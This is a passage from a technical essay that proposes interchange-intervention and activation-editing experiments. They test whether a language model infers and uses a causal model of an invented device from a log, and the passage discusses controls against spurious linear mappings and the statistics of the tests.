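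The position of the edit matters as much as the score. Kowalyshyn and colleagues edited at the last word of their prompts, where they may have transplanted a finished answer. The proposed test uses an earlier position. It puts a fixed sentence, such as "The questions are about this device", between the log and the question, and the experimenter edits the activations for that sentence. Those activations can't contain the answer because the network hasn't yet received the question.

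The network might bypass the edit by rereading the log, so the experimenter also blocks attention from the question to the log. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) took a similar precaution in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* When they swapped the activations for single facts in a prompt, they froze the activations for the other facts so that the swap couldn't alter them.

If the network still answers well with the log blocked and no activations edited, the activations for the fixed sentence must hold the information it needs about the device. If it answers poorly, it may be one of the models, like those Tang and colleagues found, that collect the relevant facts only after the question appears. The experimenter would then have to restore access to the log and edit the activations for the question. This would be weaker evidence, because those activations could include a partly computed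 answer.

### Mappings that find any algorithm

A rotation is a simple way to match activations to variables. With a more flexible mapping, interchange tests can succeed for almost any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it.

This is because a network's early layers usually preserve all the information in the input. A flexible mapping can compute the algorithm's variable from that information, then select activations that make the remaining layers produce the right output. The swap then succeeds because of computation done by the mapping, not the network.

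Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. The algorithm had to identify who received an object in sentences where one of two people gives it to the other. Flexible mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Similar mappings also worked on small trained models that had never learned the task.

The theorem makes precise the older objection that almost anything could be a model of the dax under a free enough interpretation. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They think a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense if some mapping exists, but that this claim explains little unless it can also be used to predict what the network will do in new cases. They cite research in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as one with a price in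 Turkish lira.

This reply is convincing only if the new cases differ enough from the old ones. Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible mappings worked on new sentences of the same kind, but failed when the sentences contained names that the mapping hadn't seen. For the device, the experimenter should therefore fit the mapping on one set of names and wirings and test it on others. It should also go from one kind of question to another. If a mapping fitted only on interventions gives the right answers to counterfactuals, it is unlikely to have memorised them, and the network is probably using the same representation for both. This is also the best test of reuse. (The inductive-bias probe is less suitable because it trains the network further, which changes the weights.)

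### Spurious links in simple mappings

Restricting the mapping to linear functions removes much, but not all, of the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They still found a linear mapping under which swapping the subject's gender changed which verb the model Pythia-1B was more likely to produce.

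For example, suppose two numbers describe the network's activations. The first is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the network never uses it to choose the verb. The network makes the verb plural if the second number is above zero. That number is −1 for both words because both are singular.

Another edit swaps the position along the diagonal direction, in which both numbers rise together. Moving "man" to the position of "woman" along this direction adds 2 to both numbers, so (−2, −1) becomes (0, 1) and the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap moves "woman" from (2, −1) to (0, −3), and the verb stays singular. Both results fit the invented rule, but the edit itself connected the two facts, which the network keeps separate.

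They also found a more worrying case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A plausible algorithm for this has a variable for carrying the one, and a linear mapping seemed to find it. But erasing the two directions involved lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, so those directions were hardly necessary for addition.

The geometry of the activations also showed that the mapping was spurious. In a real feature, such as the agreement between a singular subject and its verb, the unedited activations already lie in the region that produces the matching output. In the spurious cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

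An edit to the dax device could fail in the same way. One direction might reflect how often the zib was on in the log, and another might push the answer towards "no". The four questions help detect this because the correct changes go in opposite directions. Erasing the supposed link should also lower the network's scores from their unedited level on questions that depend on the link, without changing its scores on the others.

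*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing the method itself by running the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. If the random copy scores nearly as well as the trained network, most of the score comes from the mapping rather than from anything the network learned.

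The other control is a network known to contain the right causal model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to make one by training a network to pass interchange tests. If the method can't find the link in that network, its failure to find one in a language model is only weak evidence that the link is absent.

### The protocol in order

1. The program draws 100 devices and writes a log and four questions for each, with as many "yes" as "no" answers.
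2. The model answers all 400 questions immediately, without reasoning text. It then answers them again with reasoning text.
3. The program removes one link from each device and generates a new log. The model answers the same questions.
4. On a separate set of devices, with other names and wirings, the experimenter fits a linear mapping for one link at a time, using only questions about interventions.
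5. The experimenter swaps the link on the 100 test devices and counts how often all four answers come out as predicted.
6. The experimenter repeats steps 4 and 5 with shuffled labels, random directions, random weights and the network trained to contain the causal model.

If answers are independent, the standard error at chance for 400 yes-or-no questions is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points, so a score of 55% would be two standard errors above guessing. But a model that misreads a log may get several questions about the same device wrong, and a correlation of 0.3 between those answers would raise the standard error to about 3.4 points. The four-answer score avoids this problem because it counts each device once.

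Researchers also shouldn't keep adding devices until a result looks significant. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers statistical tests for interchange results that remain valid even if the experimenter looks at the data along the way. Publishing the predicted answers and permitted mappings beforehand would help. *Position* (2026), which audits ten interpretability papers, argues that researchers should state the assumptions under which their edits support a causal claim.

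Yes-or-no questions can understate what a network knows as well as overstate it, as Ding and Zhang found with questions that contradicted common sense. Nonsense names reduce this risk because they don't suggest a commonsense answer, but a low score still wouldn't prove that the network lacks a model of the device.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Score on the 400 questions | After removing a link from the log | Probe for the wiring | After editing the link in the activations |
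|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall from training | about 50% | answers stay the same | finds nothing | answers stay the same |
| Copying from the prompt | about 50% | answers follow the most similar runs, right or wrong | finds traces of the log at most | all four answers right for 6% of devices or fewer |
| Inert representation | depends on the method that produces the answers | depends on that method | finds the wiring | answers stay the same |
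| Used causal model | well above 50% | the two answers that depend on the link change | finds the wiring | the same two answers change |

Only the last column distinguishes a representation the model uses from one it doesn't use. A network with a different shortcut for each kind of question could also pass the behavioural tests, but in that network a mapping fitted on interventions would probably fail on counterfactuals.

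Success in every column would be strong evidence for the full claim, but failure in the last column would be much weaker evidence against it. Méloux and colleagues point out that networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so editing one may change nothing. The network might also encode the link in a way that no linear mapping can find. The network trained as a positive control would show whether the method works in principle, but not whether it works despite the redundancy of a large language model.

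None of these results would settle Searle's claim about understanding, which doesn't depend on what a program computes.

### With reasoning text

If a model scores about 50% without reasoning text and 90% with it, the text probably contains something the answers need, so the experimenter edits the text. The experimenter asks the model to write down the wiring it infers from the log, then removes one link from this summary. A new conversation contains only the edited summary and the same four questions, so the model can't consult the log.

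Passing both stages would show that the model can build a causal model from evidence, write it down and reason from it. It wouldn't show that the model does this when nobody asks for a summary. Testing that would require a similar edit to the model's ordinary reasoning text.

Activation edits are less practical in the version with reasoning text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most methods for tracing a network's computations explain a single token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to explain. The version without reasoning text is therefore better for finding a causal model in the activations.

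### Open and closed models

Anyone can run the behavioural steps on a closed model, including the changed logs and the edited summaries, but the version without text is possible only if the developer lets users switch reasoning off. Probes and activation edits require access to the network itself, so outside researchers can use them only on models with public weights, which tend to be weaker than the best closed models. Developers could run these tests on their own models.

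Computation also limits how many edits an experiment can test. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports 1,000 edits for smaller networks but only 100 per condition for the open model GPT-OSS, because each edit took more computation. With 100 yes-or-no answers, the standard error at chance is 5 percentage points, which is still small enough to detect a large effect.

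Much of the behavioural part has precedents in *CausalARC* and in tests by Astorga and colleagues, who gave the model each system's code instead of a log. Lampinen and colleagues' agent did have to infer the causal structure from experiments, but it was a small network trained for that task.

The closest precedent for the edit is *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026). Its prompts state the links of a graph, such as "A → B is present". The researchers compute how the activations change when "present" is replaced with "absent", and add that difference to the activations in the original run. They make the same edit when the model has to read off a direct link and when it has to combine links into a path. They then compare the edit's effect on questions that depend on the edited link with its effect on questions that don't.

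In that study the prompt states the link, so the network only has to read it, and a path through a graph needn't involve causes. Nobody seems to have edited a causal link that a language model inferred from a log, as represented in its activations, and then checked the model's answers about both interventions and counterfactuals.
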